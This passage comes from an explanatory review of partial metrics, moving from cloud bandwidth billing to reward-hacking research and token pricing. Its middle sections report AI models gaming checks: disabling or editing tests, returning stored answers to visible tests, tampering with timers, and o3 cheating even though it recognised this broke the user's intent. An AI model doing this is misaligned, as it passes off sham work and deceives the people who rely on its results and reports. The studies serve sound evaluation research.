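The figure of 56 links comes from a cloud provider that Singh, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) studied in *Cost-effective Cloud Edge Traffic Engineering with Cascara*. Every five minutes, Cascara sets how much outgoing traffic to send over each link. It is an optimiser with hand-written rules, so it did not have to be trained to find the free intervals. Singh's dissertation, *Traffic Engineering in Planet-Scale Cloud Networks* (2021), describes Cascara in detail.

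Singh illustrates the idea with two links, three intervals and a bill based on the median instead of the 95th percentile. Each link can carry 5 units and costs 1 per billed unit.

| | Interval 1 | Interval 2 | Interval 3 | Billed (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total demand | 2 | 5 | 3 | |
| Equal split, each link | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Uneven split, link A | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Uneven split, link B | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

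Splitting the traffic equally costs 3 in total. The uneven split carries the same traffic for 2, because each link takes a large burst in only one interval, which does not raise its median.

Cascara applies the same idea to a whole month. It chooses a total rate to pay for and assigns this to the cheapest links first. When demand exceeds the total, it runs some links near full capacity, each for at most 5 percent of the month. If the free intervals run out, it has to raise the total, which wastes the intervals it has already used. Cascara bases its starting total on the previous month, which gave the right value 64 percent of the time.

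Singh tested Cascara on recorded traffic from June 2018 to June 2019, using the links to three North American ISPs that accounted for most of the provider's bandwidth costs on the continent. An optimiser that knew each month's demand in advance cut the bill by 65 percent on average. Cascara, which did not know future demand, cut it by 55 percent.

Two comparisons suggest that the free intervals account for much of this saving. A method that approximated the 95th percentile with the average of the busiest 10 percent of intervals saved only 11 percent on the same traffic. The optimiser with advance knowledge also saved about 40 percent when Singh set the same price for every link, so the savings do not come only from moving traffic to cheaper ISPs.

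The bill leaves out latency, the delay that users experience. A program that minimized only the bill could send traffic through a distant city to use a free interval there. Singh therefore ran a version that sends each user's traffic only through the site that normally serves that user. This version saved between 11 and 50 percent per site and 21 percent overall. The limit on latency probably explains part of the drop in savings from 55 percent, but this version also had to check which links had a route to each user.

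Singh and colleagues describe the added latency as bounded by 3 milliseconds. In the measurements behind this figure, the difference between the usual route and an alternative at the same site was below 3 milliseconds 80 percent of the time. The limit is therefore better understood as typical than as a guarantee for every user.

### A scheduler in daily use

Lin, Lv and colleagues (2025) built Oceanus, a scheduler for a content delivery network, which stores copies of videos and other files on servers close to users. A company now uses Oceanus to run the network, which has more than 2,300 server sites. Like Cascara, Oceanus deliberately fills the free 5 percent of intervals and treats service quality as a constraint. In tests on recorded traffic, it cut bandwidth costs by 21.4 percent, compared with 8.1 percent for Cascara.

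Cascara did worse here partly because small errors in a plan can be very expensive. At one site, the plan implied a billed rate of 10 percent of capacity. Excess traffic in 0.1 percent of the intervals, about 45 minutes in the month, raised that rate to 72 percent. The site had already used up its free intervals, so these extra intervals set the whole month's bill, like the sixth burst in the earlier example.

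Oceanus calculates a marginal price for each site, which is how much the month's bill would rise if the site ran at full capacity for one more interval. The price is zero while the site has free intervals left. Oceanus sends bursts to the sites with the lowest price and, among those, to the ones that have used the fewest free intervals. It also updates its estimate of demand every day, because monthly totals varied too much for the previous month to be a reliable guide.

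### A neural network trained on the bill

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Quantile Optimization for Edge-Cloud Networking*, trained a neural network to assign traffic to links. They state explicitly that the "top 5% traffic in any billing month is free" as long as the link can carry it. For each link, the cost is

price × max(0, 95th-percentile rate − basic capacity)

where the basic capacity is covered by a fixed rent. The training objective adds up these costs and includes penalties for breaking constraints, such as a ceiling on the billed rate.

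The problems were small and artificial, each with ten users, four ISPs, eight types of traffic, 48 intervals and randomly generated demand. Du and colleagues used 100 problems for training and another 100 for testing. For every type of traffic in every interval, the neural network gives a probability to each permitted choice of links. The program then draws several complete plans from these probabilities and keeps the cheapest valid one.

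They compared the network with a program that chose among the permitted links at random, and with the commercial solver Gurobi, set to stop at its first valid plan. They also gave each plan to Gurobi as a starting point and let it search for up to 300 seconds.

| Source of the plan | Average cost | Average time | Cost after Gurobi's search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6,272 | 0.6 s | 2,300 |
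| Trained network | 3,607 | 2.2 s | 1,752 |
| Gurobi's first valid plan | 476,183 | 95 s | 2,345 |

The trained network's plans cost 42 percent less than the random ones. Its advantage over Gurobi is weak evidence that its plans are good, because the first valid plan a solver finds can be very poor. Further search by Gurobi halved the cost of the network's plans, so they were far from the best possible.

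These results show that the network learned to lower the bill, but they don't show whether it learned to use the free intervals, because Du and colleagues report total costs and not how the traffic on each link varied over time. The network could instead have lowered the bill by keeping more links within their basic capacity in ordinary intervals, which would help even if no intervals were free.

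The design also makes it difficult for the network to use the free intervals deliberately. Its input covers the traffic and link capacities for one interval at a time, with no record of which links have already had a burst. The battery controller at Solaize, by contrast, could observe the highest draw so far. With 48 intervals, only about two per link are free, so the network would need a rule based on current demand alone to avoid using too many. Training might have produced such a rule, because the training cost ignores the highest samples and the physical link capacity was too high to limit any burst. It would help to train a second network on a bill that counts every interval and compare the bursts in the two sets of plans.

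### What free bursts cost the provider

The provider sets the 5 percent allowance and customers know about it, so using it breaks no agreement. The allowance can also be cheap to offer. Yang, You and colleagues (2022), in *Network Bandwidth Allocation Problem for Cloud Computing*, note that most networks have more capacity than they normally need, which usually leaves room for bursts. But this spare capacity is enough only if customers don't all use it at once.

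Suppose a provider has 20 customers who each send 1,000 Mbps most of the time and 10,000 Mbps in 5 percent of intervals. The provider bills each of them for 1,000 Mbps, no matter when the bursts happen.

| When customers burst | Total billed | Provider's highest load | 95th percentile of provider's load |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 20,000 Mbps | 29,000 Mbps | 29,000 Mbps |
| All together | 20,000 Mbps | 200,000 Mbps | 20,000 Mbps |

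If the bursts coincide, the provider needs almost seven times as much capacity, but its income is the same. The last column matters if the provider also buys from a larger network under percentile billing. It would then pay for 29,000 Mbps when the bursts are spread out, but only 20,000 Mbps when they coincide, because the coinciding bursts would fall within the provider's own free intervals and the larger network would have to carry them without charge.

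Customers have some reason to burst at the same time. Zhan and colleagues prove that a customer with one link and known demand does best by using the free intervals when its demand is highest and limiting its traffic the rest of the time. Cascara and Oceanus also schedule their bursts for times of high demand. If most customers serve people who watch videos in the evening, their bursts are likely to coincide.

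A fairer bill might depend on how much each customer adds to the provider's costs. Economists often measure this with the *Shapley value*. A customer's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the total cost when customers join the network one by one, averaged over all possible joining orders.

Suppose customers A and B each send 10,000 Mbps in the evening and C sends 10,000 Mbps at night, all for several hours a day. The provider needs 20,000 Mbps of capacity. C adds to this only if it joins first, which happens in a third of the possible joining orders, so its share is about 3,300 Mbps. A and B's shares are about 8,300 Mbps each. Percentile billing charges each customer for 10,000 Mbps.

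In *Volume-based Transit Pricing*, Raja, Dhamdhere and colleagues worked out which percentile would give each customer a bill closest to that customer's Shapley value. They used traffic from SWITCH, a network that connects about 50 Swiss research and education sites, and from an internet exchange in Slovakia. The percentile varied widely between customers and was often far from the 95th.

However, their Shapley calculation shares out a cost based on the 95th percentile of the provider's total traffic, which leaves out the provider's busiest 5 percent of intervals. It would therefore miss most of the harm in the second row of the table. They also say that the customers' billed rates trivially add up to at least this percentile. The first row is a counterexample, since the provider bills for 20,000 Mbps but may have to pay for 29,000.

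Another measure in the same paper, the *provision ratio*, does count the busiest intervals. It is a customer's average traffic during the provider's busiest 5 percent of intervals, divided by the rate on the customer's bill. A customer with perfectly steady traffic has a ratio of 1. If all 20 customers in the example burst together, each has a ratio of 10. Raja and colleagues found that this ratio ranked pairs of SWITCH customers in the same order as the Shapley calculation 76 to 82 percent of the time. It is much easier to compute.

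They also ranked customers by their bills and by how often their busiest intervals overlapped with the provider's. In January 2012, about 16 percent of SWITCH's customers had a high overlap but a relatively low bill, and 15 percent had the reverse. This is good evidence that percentile bills can be a poor guide to what a customer costs the provider. But it doesn't show that anyone was exploiting the free intervals, because differences in the hours when people use each network could produce the same pattern.

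Clegg and colleagues use the Shapley value to give traffic a more useful marginal price. They calculate how much the cost would rise if an imaginary extra user sent a little more data at a given time, averaged over all the orders in which users could be added. This price changes smoothly with traffic, so a scheduler can compare links and hours before it knows which interval will set the bill. In tests on traffic from a European ISP and a Japanese academic network, it led to large savings even when the scheduler could move only a small share of the traffic. These savings were on the customer's bill, so they don't show whether the provider's costs fell too.

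The same is true of Cascara and Oceanus, whose tests measured the customer's bill and service quality but not the ISPs' costs. Both programs mainly change which link carries the data, and the total amount stays the same. If an ISP carries the same traffic to the same users over a different link, its costs may hardly change, and the customer's saving is mostly lost income for the ISP. If the bursts force the ISP to install larger links, its costs rise as well. Singh argues that shifting traffic is reasonable as long as it stays within the links' capacity, since both networks agreed on the price. Singh also acknowledges in the dissertation that partners who carry traffic for free might reconsider their agreements if they received much more of it, so the tests included only links that the cloud provider pays for.

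## Experiments that record both the measured score and the true one

The tests of network schedulers left out the provider's costs. An experiment can avoid this kind of omission by recording two scores. Researchers train a system on one score, or use that score to choose among its attempts, and record a second score that is hidden from the system. They increase the optimisation pressure, for example with longer training, a larger neural network or more attempts, and compare how the two scores change. Leike and colleagues built a hidden score into their small gridworlds, and later experiments have used one in simulated traffic, medicine and software.

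Researchers also have to define the hidden score, and their definition can decide whether a result counts as a failure.

### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used reinforcement learning to train programs in four simulations. In the first, the program drives a few cars among simulated human drivers. In the second, it sets how strict social distancing is during an epidemic in a population based on Austin, Texas. In the third, it plays Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane over a river, and in the fourth, it gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes.

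For each simulation they wrote a true reward and one or more flawed versions to train on. Some versions gave a part of the true reward too little weight ("misweighting"). Others used a different quantity to represent the same idea ("ontological" errors) or measured the right thing in only some places or times ("scope" errors). This is what happened as they made the neural networks larger:

| Simulation | Flaw in the measured reward | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
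|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average velocity instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Velocity measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
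| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk instead of treatment cost | Yes | No |

Only one of the four misweighted rewards led to a fall, compared with four of the five that replaced, omitted or only partly measured something. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a quarter of the correct weight achieved most of the value. But Pan and colleagues chose the nine flaws themselves, so the proportions are weak evidence about rewards in general.

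The sudden falls are the paper's best-known result. Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In four cases the program switched to a different strategy at a certain size, and the true reward dropped sharply while the measured one rose. They call these switches phase transitions. Extending the trend from the smaller networks would not have predicted the drops.

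The experiments also tested other kinds of pressure. Finer control over a car's acceleration lowered the true reward and left the measured one about the same. More testing for infections, which gave the program better information, tended to lower the true reward slightly. In Riverraid, longer training raised both rewards at first and then lowered the true one, although larger networks had not had this effect with the same kind of flaw. A reward that looks safe under one kind of pressure can therefore fail under another.

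Across 30 trial runs of each trained program, the two rewards were positively correlated in most cases, including cases where training had lowered the true reward, so checking beforehand whether they agree would not have been enough either. The correlation was negative only when average velocity replaced commute time.

### Traffic outside the monitored stretch

Of the nine rewards, the one that measured velocity only near a merge is the most like a bill that leaves a region unpriced. In this task, a ramp joins a highway and the program controls some of the cars, but the reward ignores their velocity away from the merge. Pan and colleagues compare this to a city that monitors only its highways because monitoring every road is too expensive, and so pushes congestion onto local streets. They later labelled 16 of the programs trained on this reward according to their true reward, and 9 were problematic.

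Suppose ten cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all eleven pass the monitored stretch at 19 metres per second. If it stops on the ramp, the other ten can drive at 20.

| | Ramp car merges | Ramp car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed near the merge | 19 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Average speed of all cars | 19 m/s | 18.2 m/s |
| Ramp car's journey | Ends normally | Never ends |

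A program rewarded for speed near the merge would stop the ramp car. Monitoring the ramp as well would fix the problem in this case, because stopping the ramp car lowers the average speed over all cars. But if merging slowed every car to 18 metres per second, stopping the ramp car would raise that average too, from 18 to 18.2.

Pan and colleagues observed this second problem when they used average velocity in place of commute time. Programs with small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the others slightly. Programs with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The highway cars greatly outnumbered the stopped ones, so the average velocity went up, but so did the average commute. A stopped car can lower the average velocity only by its small share, but its commute time grows for as long as it waits. Measuring the whole road therefore helps only if the measured quantity is the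 right one.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect problematic programs by comparing their actions with those of a smaller program that people had checked. When the measured score counted velocity only near the merge, their three detectors gave a problematic program a higher warning score than an acceptable one 57 to 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

### The price of insulin

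In the diabetes simulation, the program decides every five minutes how much insulin to give. Its measured reward is based on a medical index of the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. The true reward is the expected cost of treatment, made up of emergency hospital visits at $1,350 each and insulin at $0.32 per unit. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin, and the total cost went up.

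The true reward therefore consists only of treatment cost, and health affects it only through the hospital bill. The paper's summary of the nine cases lists the objective as minimising health risk, but the paper uses cost to decide whether the case counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues explain that they take the view of a patient with little money, who may prefer the cheapest treatment to the safest.

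At these prices, one hospital visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin. Suppose a larger network avoids one visit by using 5,000 extra units. The insulin costs $1,600, so the patient is $250 worse off by the paper's measure. A patient who would pay more than $250 to avoid the emergency is better off, and so is one whose insulin costs $0.20 per unit. The experiment shows that pursuing one quantity can worsen another, but whether that was a failure depends on what the patient wants.

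The epidemic case also depends on a value judgement. The larger network imposed restrictions sooner and kept intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It scored worse because the true reward included the political damage of acting before the public could see many infections. Some voters might well prefer the larger network's policy.

### Over-optimised reward models

A formula computes the measured reward in these simulations, but in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model does. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies what happens as a language model is increasingly optimized for a reward model's score.

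Paying people to judge enough answers would have been expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and recorded the gold model's score, which the optimisation never used.

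They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and original models, the gold score R closely followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

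R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α represents the early gain and β how quickly the reward model's errors outweigh it. For best-of-n, d depends only on n, because the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
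| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The first ten answers bring most of the benefit, and choosing from 60,000 gives a worse result than choosing from ten. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction with values up to 60,000, which is better evidence than a curve fitted after the results were known.

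Larger reward models and more training data both gave higher gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The size of the language model being optimised mattered less than the results of Pan and colleagues might suggest. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its two scores was nearly the same.

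A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. It didn't raise the gold score at any given KL distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

They also considered whether random noise in the small reward model could explain the fall. Kwa and colleagues also showed that if the errors are independent and light-tailed, choosing higher scores still raises true quality. If quality and error are normally distributed with equal variances, each extra point of score adds half a point of true quality on average. True quality fell, so at least some of the errors must have had another form.

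The weakness of the experiment is that the gold score comes from a model instead of a person. That model belongs to the same GPT-3 family as the smaller reward models, so if they all overrate the same kind of bad answer, the gold score will not reveal the error.

Later work found the same rise and fall without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, and used GPT-4's choices between answers as the second score. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, but a curve with the best-of-n shape fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the general pattern. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues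 varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect. It focuses on how much over-optimisation limits the performance training can achieve.

### Passing the test or solving the puzzle

Computer code allows a more exact comparison, because a program can check both scores. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) bases its experiment on an arithmetic game in which the player combines a set of numbers, using each once, to reach a target. If the numbers are 3, 5 and 8 and the target is 16, a correct answer is (5 − 3) × 8.

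The language model receives one file with the puzzle and another with a test that checks the answer, and it returns both. The measured reward is 1 if the returned test passes, and training adds a small reward for correct formatting. The true reward is 1 only if the answer solves the original puzzle. A model can earn the measured reward without the true one by changing the puzzle or the test, and Khalifa and colleagues count exactly these cases as reward hacking.

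They first trained eight open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning alone. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzles.

Many developers begin instead by training a model to imitate a stronger one. Khalifa and colleagues collected 16,000 responses from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. o4-mini had cheated in about 1.2 percent of these, or fewer than 200, usually after failing to find a solution. The filter could not remove the cheating responses because it used the measured reward.

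After imitating these responses, several of the previously honest models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80 to 90 percent in training and became worse at solving the puzzles honestly. Llama 3.1 8B still almost never cheated, and two smaller models stayed below 20 percent.

The researchers then removed the cheating responses and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78 percent of the puzzles. This is strong evidence that those responses caused the change in this model, although reinforcement learning was needed to make a rare behavior common.

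In a further test they fixed the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that cheated. Three small models began to cheat later when the share was 5 percent than when it was 10 or 20 percent. One of them, Llama 3.2 3B, eventually reached a cheating rate of about 80 percent whatever the share. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19 percent with the 5 percent share, well below the 60 percent it had reached with no examples. A mostly honest set of examples may therefore have reduced its cheating, perhaps by making it better at the puzzles.

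The examples also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B, which had imitated o4-mini, almost always disabled the test. Qwen2.5-3B, trained by reinforcement learning alone, changed the target to a number it could reach.

Some of the behaviour carried over to ordinary programming problems. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, the researchers showed the models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3 to 38 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 4 to 41 percent for a related coding model. On harder problems, the rates after training were 10 to 14 percent. The researchers used another language model to identify cheating. Its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial, so these figures are less exact than those for the puzzles.

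Khalifa and colleagues deliberately built in the loophole. The instructions also told each model that it would earn a reward only if the test passed and the formatting was right. The experiment therefore shows how cheating can develop once a model can edit its own test, but it does not measure how many developers allow this. Khalifa and colleagues note that other researchers have documented the same kind of access in real training systems.

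### Visible and hidden tests for large programs

Most software projects have no exact true score. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) approximates one with a second, hidden set of tests. Its 30 tasks range from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. A coding agent, which is a language model that can edit files and run programs, receives a written specification and a set of visible tests that each cover one feature. The hidden tests combine the same features, as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check filtering, joining and grouping separately, while a hidden test uses all three in one query.

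The reward hacking gap is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests with every model tried, but the gaps varied widely:

- **Task size.** For tasks under 10,000 lines, the largest gap was 21 percentage points. For tasks over 25,000 lines it reached 100. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size, but size explained only about a fifth of the variation.
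- **Model.** Models with higher scores on a general knowledge test had smaller gaps, though none had a gap of zero. Even so, Anthropic's Claude Code had average gaps of 43 to 48 points with each of the three search methods tried.
- **Amount of search.** The gap did not disappear when agents had more steps to improve their programs, and in several settings it grew.

The SpecBench result for models seems to contradict Pan and colleagues, who found that larger networks did more harm, but the tasks differ. In the traffic simulation, stopping the ramp car was the best way to earn the measured reward, so a more capable program was more likely to find it. In SpecBench, a program that takes no shortcuts can pass every visible test, and a stronger model has less need of shortcuts because it is more likely to be able to write such a program.

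In one case, OpenAI's Codex agent had to write a compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a computer. During the search, it produced a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. It later produced a program that only looked up stored answers to the visible tests, and this passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search method compared only visible scores, so it kept the lookup program and discarded the real compiler.

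Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent had written each feature separately, and the features didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones for this reason. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, but Khalifa and colleagues argue that ordinary mistakes can also lead a program to pass visible tests and fail hidden ones. A SpecBench gap is therefore best read as the amount by which the visible score overstates the program's quality, rather than as a rate of cheating.

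The gap can also make a program look better than it is, since a program that passes no tests has a gap of zero. The hidden tests are a sample, sometimes a small one. The database task has only 11, so each is worth nine points.

Tests can also miss a whole category of behaviour. Zhao and colleagues examined a 186,000-line compiler that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed a standard suite of more than 900 test programs, but only 83.3 percent of SpecBench's hidden tests. It handled valid programs well, passing over 97 percent of the hidden tests that combined features. Its main fault, which the standard suite never checked for, was that it accepted invalid programs.

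Showing the agents more tests had mixed effects. When the visible tests included combinations of features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task. It hardly changed on several other tasks, which suggests that the agents could not yet write those programs properly, no matter how clear the goal was.

Reading the code is another way to check whether a high score is genuine. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of smaller programming problems, compared hidden tests with a language model that judged each solution. The judge was very effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added little. The two results are compatible, because a stored answer in a short program is easier to spot than a poor design in 50,000 lines.

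### Objectives that measure running time

Programmers often want code to run faster, and a computer can measure running time precisely, but the timer covers only the period between its start and stop. Suppose a script takes 100 seconds, and an agent can reduce the measured time either by speeding up the script or by preparing the answer before the timer starts.

| | Before the clock starts | While the clock runs | Total |
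|---|---|---|---|
| Original script | 0 s | 100 s | 100 s |
| Faster method | 0 s | 60 s | 60 s |
| Answer prepared in advance | 100 s | 2 s | 102 s |

The prepared answer has by far the best measured time but the worst total time. It would be an improvement for someone who needed the same answer many times, but not for someone with new data each time.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found this behaviour in OpenAI's o3. One of its tasks, as BlueDot describes it, is to reduce the running time of a script that fine-tunes a language model, while keeping the resulting model the same within a tolerance. Another is to write a fast program for a graphics processor. METR's *Recent frontier models are reward hacking* (2025) gives these counts for an early version of o3:

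| Tasks | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning script (timed) | 21 of 21 |
| Graphics program (timed) | 6 of 24 |
| Solving contest problems in Rust | 12 of 28 |
| All tasks in RE-Bench, including the three above | 39 of 128 |
| All tasks in HCAST, a larger collection | 8 of 1,087 |

In the fine-tuning task, o3 typically computed the answer beforehand and stored it, which made the script appear very fast. In the graphics task, it interfered with the clock or copied the correct answer that the grading program had already computed. Computing an answer beforehand moves the work outside the timed period. Interfering with the clock is more like tampering with an electricity meter, because the reported time is wrong even for the period it is supposed to cover.

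o3's overall cheating rates differ by a factor of more than 40. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more in RE-Bench because it could see the entire scoring program there. RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR used different software to run the model on them. No experiment separated these explanations or tested whether timing itself makes cheating more likely. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest* (2025) reports that METR found cheating in 1 to 2 percent of all attempts in an earlier evaluation.

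METR had designed its tasks to resist cheating, so these loopholes were accidental, unlike the one in Countdown-Code, which makes the result more relevant to ordinary work. The counts are probably too low, because METR inspected every run for only three task types, those where it had already found cheating after seeing a suspiciously high score. For HCAST, it relied on another language model to flag suspicious runs.

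Unlike the CoastRunners program, which had no information that its designers wanted it to race, o3 could often recognise that it was cheating. After o3 made one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no each time. Instructions against cheating made little difference. On the fine-tuning task, o3 planned to cheat at the start of 80 percent of runs with the original prompt, and the same share when METR added a request not to cheat. The share was 95 percent when METR asked it to use only methods the designer probably intended. Each figure comes from 20 runs, so the difference between 80 and 95 percent is only three runs. People who attempted METR's tasks could earn more money for better scores, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way.

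In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include with SpecBench, agents optimised 43 small programs for graphics processors and saw only how fast each ran in isolation. The researchers then put each program into the training of a complete AI model and measured how fast the training ran. They counted a result as reward hacking if the program was faster in isolation but training was no faster, or failed. In a second set of ten tasks, agents looked for better methods for problems such as scheduling and packing, with a few visible cases and many hidden ones.

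| Model | Graphics programs | Scheduling, packing and similar |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

The model with the highest rate in one column has the lowest in the other, so neither column is a general ranking of honesty. The rates for graphics programs also include honest work that did not help. If a program accounts for 5 percent of training time, making it twice as fast shortens training by only 2.5 percent, and small delays elsewhere can cancel that gain. However, some agents disabled calculations that training needs, which makes the isolated program faster but useless for training.

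The share of graphics programs that had improved in isolation exceeded the share that had improved training by 26.4 percentage points after 10 optimisation steps and by 57.8 points after 100. Most of the real improvements seem to have come in the early steps.

By 2026, cheating could make an entire evaluation hard to interpret. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of software task, measured in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with the same software. METR doesn't report a separate rate for timed tasks.

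### Rates in current models

Three groups published cheating rates for several models in the second half of 2026. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the UK government's AI safety institute gave five models hacking exercises with explicit rules. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* describes CheatBench, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety built. The security company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports the lowest rates from Gray Swan's tests, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the high ones.

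| Test | Low rates | High rates |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute, July | Claude Mythos Preview 7.8%, Claude Opus 4.7 9.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6%, GPT-5.4 14.1% |
| CheatBench, October | Claude Opus 5.5 11%, Muse Spark 1.3 39% | Gemini 75%, Grok 78% |
| Gray Swan, December | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, Claude Fable 5.2 4.1% | Grok 4.7 50.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |

Gray Swan also measured 4.1 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, about a third of its rate on CheatBench. The tests use different tasks and definitions of cheating, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing which test it came from. The large differences between models on the same test are more informative, and suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. The UK institute found no clear link between capability and cheating, and attributes much of the difference to training methods, including alignment training. It treats its rates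 as lower bounds because the language model that checked the runs may have missed some cases.

None of these rates shows how often models cheat in everyday use. That depends on two quantities:

share of tasks exploited = share of tasks with a usable gap × rate of exploitation where there is one

A test with built-in loopholes measures how often a model exploits the loopholes it meets, but not how often real tasks contain them. If a model exploits half of the loopholes it meets, but only one real task in a hundred has one, it cheats in 0.5 percent of tasks. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* similarly criticizes artificial tests, particularly those that give models impossible tasks to see whether they cheat. It reports that models also exploited the scoring of GSO, a benchmark in which they try to speed up code, although those tasks are realistic and solvable. This shows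 that usable gaps occur without anyone planting them, at least in benchmarks. Estimating how often they occur in ordinary work would require checking the results of a random sample of real tasks by hand.

Even a low exploit rate can matter for an agent that encounters many loopholes. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar, writes that agents encounter such opportunities many times a day. If an agent encountered 20 in a day, each independent of the others, an exploit rate of 4.1 percent would give it a 57 percent chance of exploiting at least one. At a rate of 0.8 percent, the chance would be 15 percent.

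## Pricing AI computation when only part of it is metered

Companies that sell access to language models also bill by a partial measure. Answering a question takes processor time, memory and electricity, but most of these companies charge by the *token*, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. Under this kind of billing, the seller may be the one able to exploit the gap, because it gains when the bill goes up.

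### What the customer pays for

A typical bill has one price for input tokens, which make up the customer's request, and a higher price for output tokens. The output often includes more than the answer, because many models write out their reasoning first and some applications generate several candidate answers but deliver only one. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models return only a short summary of their reasoning but that customers pay for all of it.

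Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Who Pays for Thinking?*, give list prices of $0.20 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens for one model, Qwen3.8-27B. Suppose a customer sends it 1,000 requests of the following size:

| | Tokens per request | Charge for 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 2,000 | $0.40 |
| Visible answer | 500 | $1.25 |
| Hidden reasoning | 6,000 | $15.00 |
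| Total | 8,500 | $16.65 |

Hidden reasoning accounts for 90 percent of this bill. It may well be worth the money, since it often improves the answer, but the customer can't tell from the bill whether less reasoning would have produced an equally good answer.

### Who gains from a longer computation

Feng and Stiller model a chain of three parties. Customers pay a model firm, and the model firm pays a cloud company to run the computation. One of the two companies decides how many attempts the model makes at each request. In the basic version, the cloud company bears the whole cost of running the machines, which contain graphics processors (GPUs). This is how more attempts affect the profit of whichever company decides:

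| How the firm pays the cloud company | Who decides | Customers pay per token | Customers pay a fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the GPU hour | Model firm | Rises if the extra token revenue exceeds the charge for extra hours | Falls |
| By the GPU hour | Cloud company | Rises if the charge for extra hours exceeds their cost | Same as per token |
| Flat capacity fee | Model firm | Rises | No change |
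| Flat capacity fee | Cloud company | Falls | Falls |
| Share of the customer's payment | Model firm | Rises | No change |
| Share of the customer's payment | Cloud company | Rises if its share of the extra revenue exceeds the extra cost | Falls |

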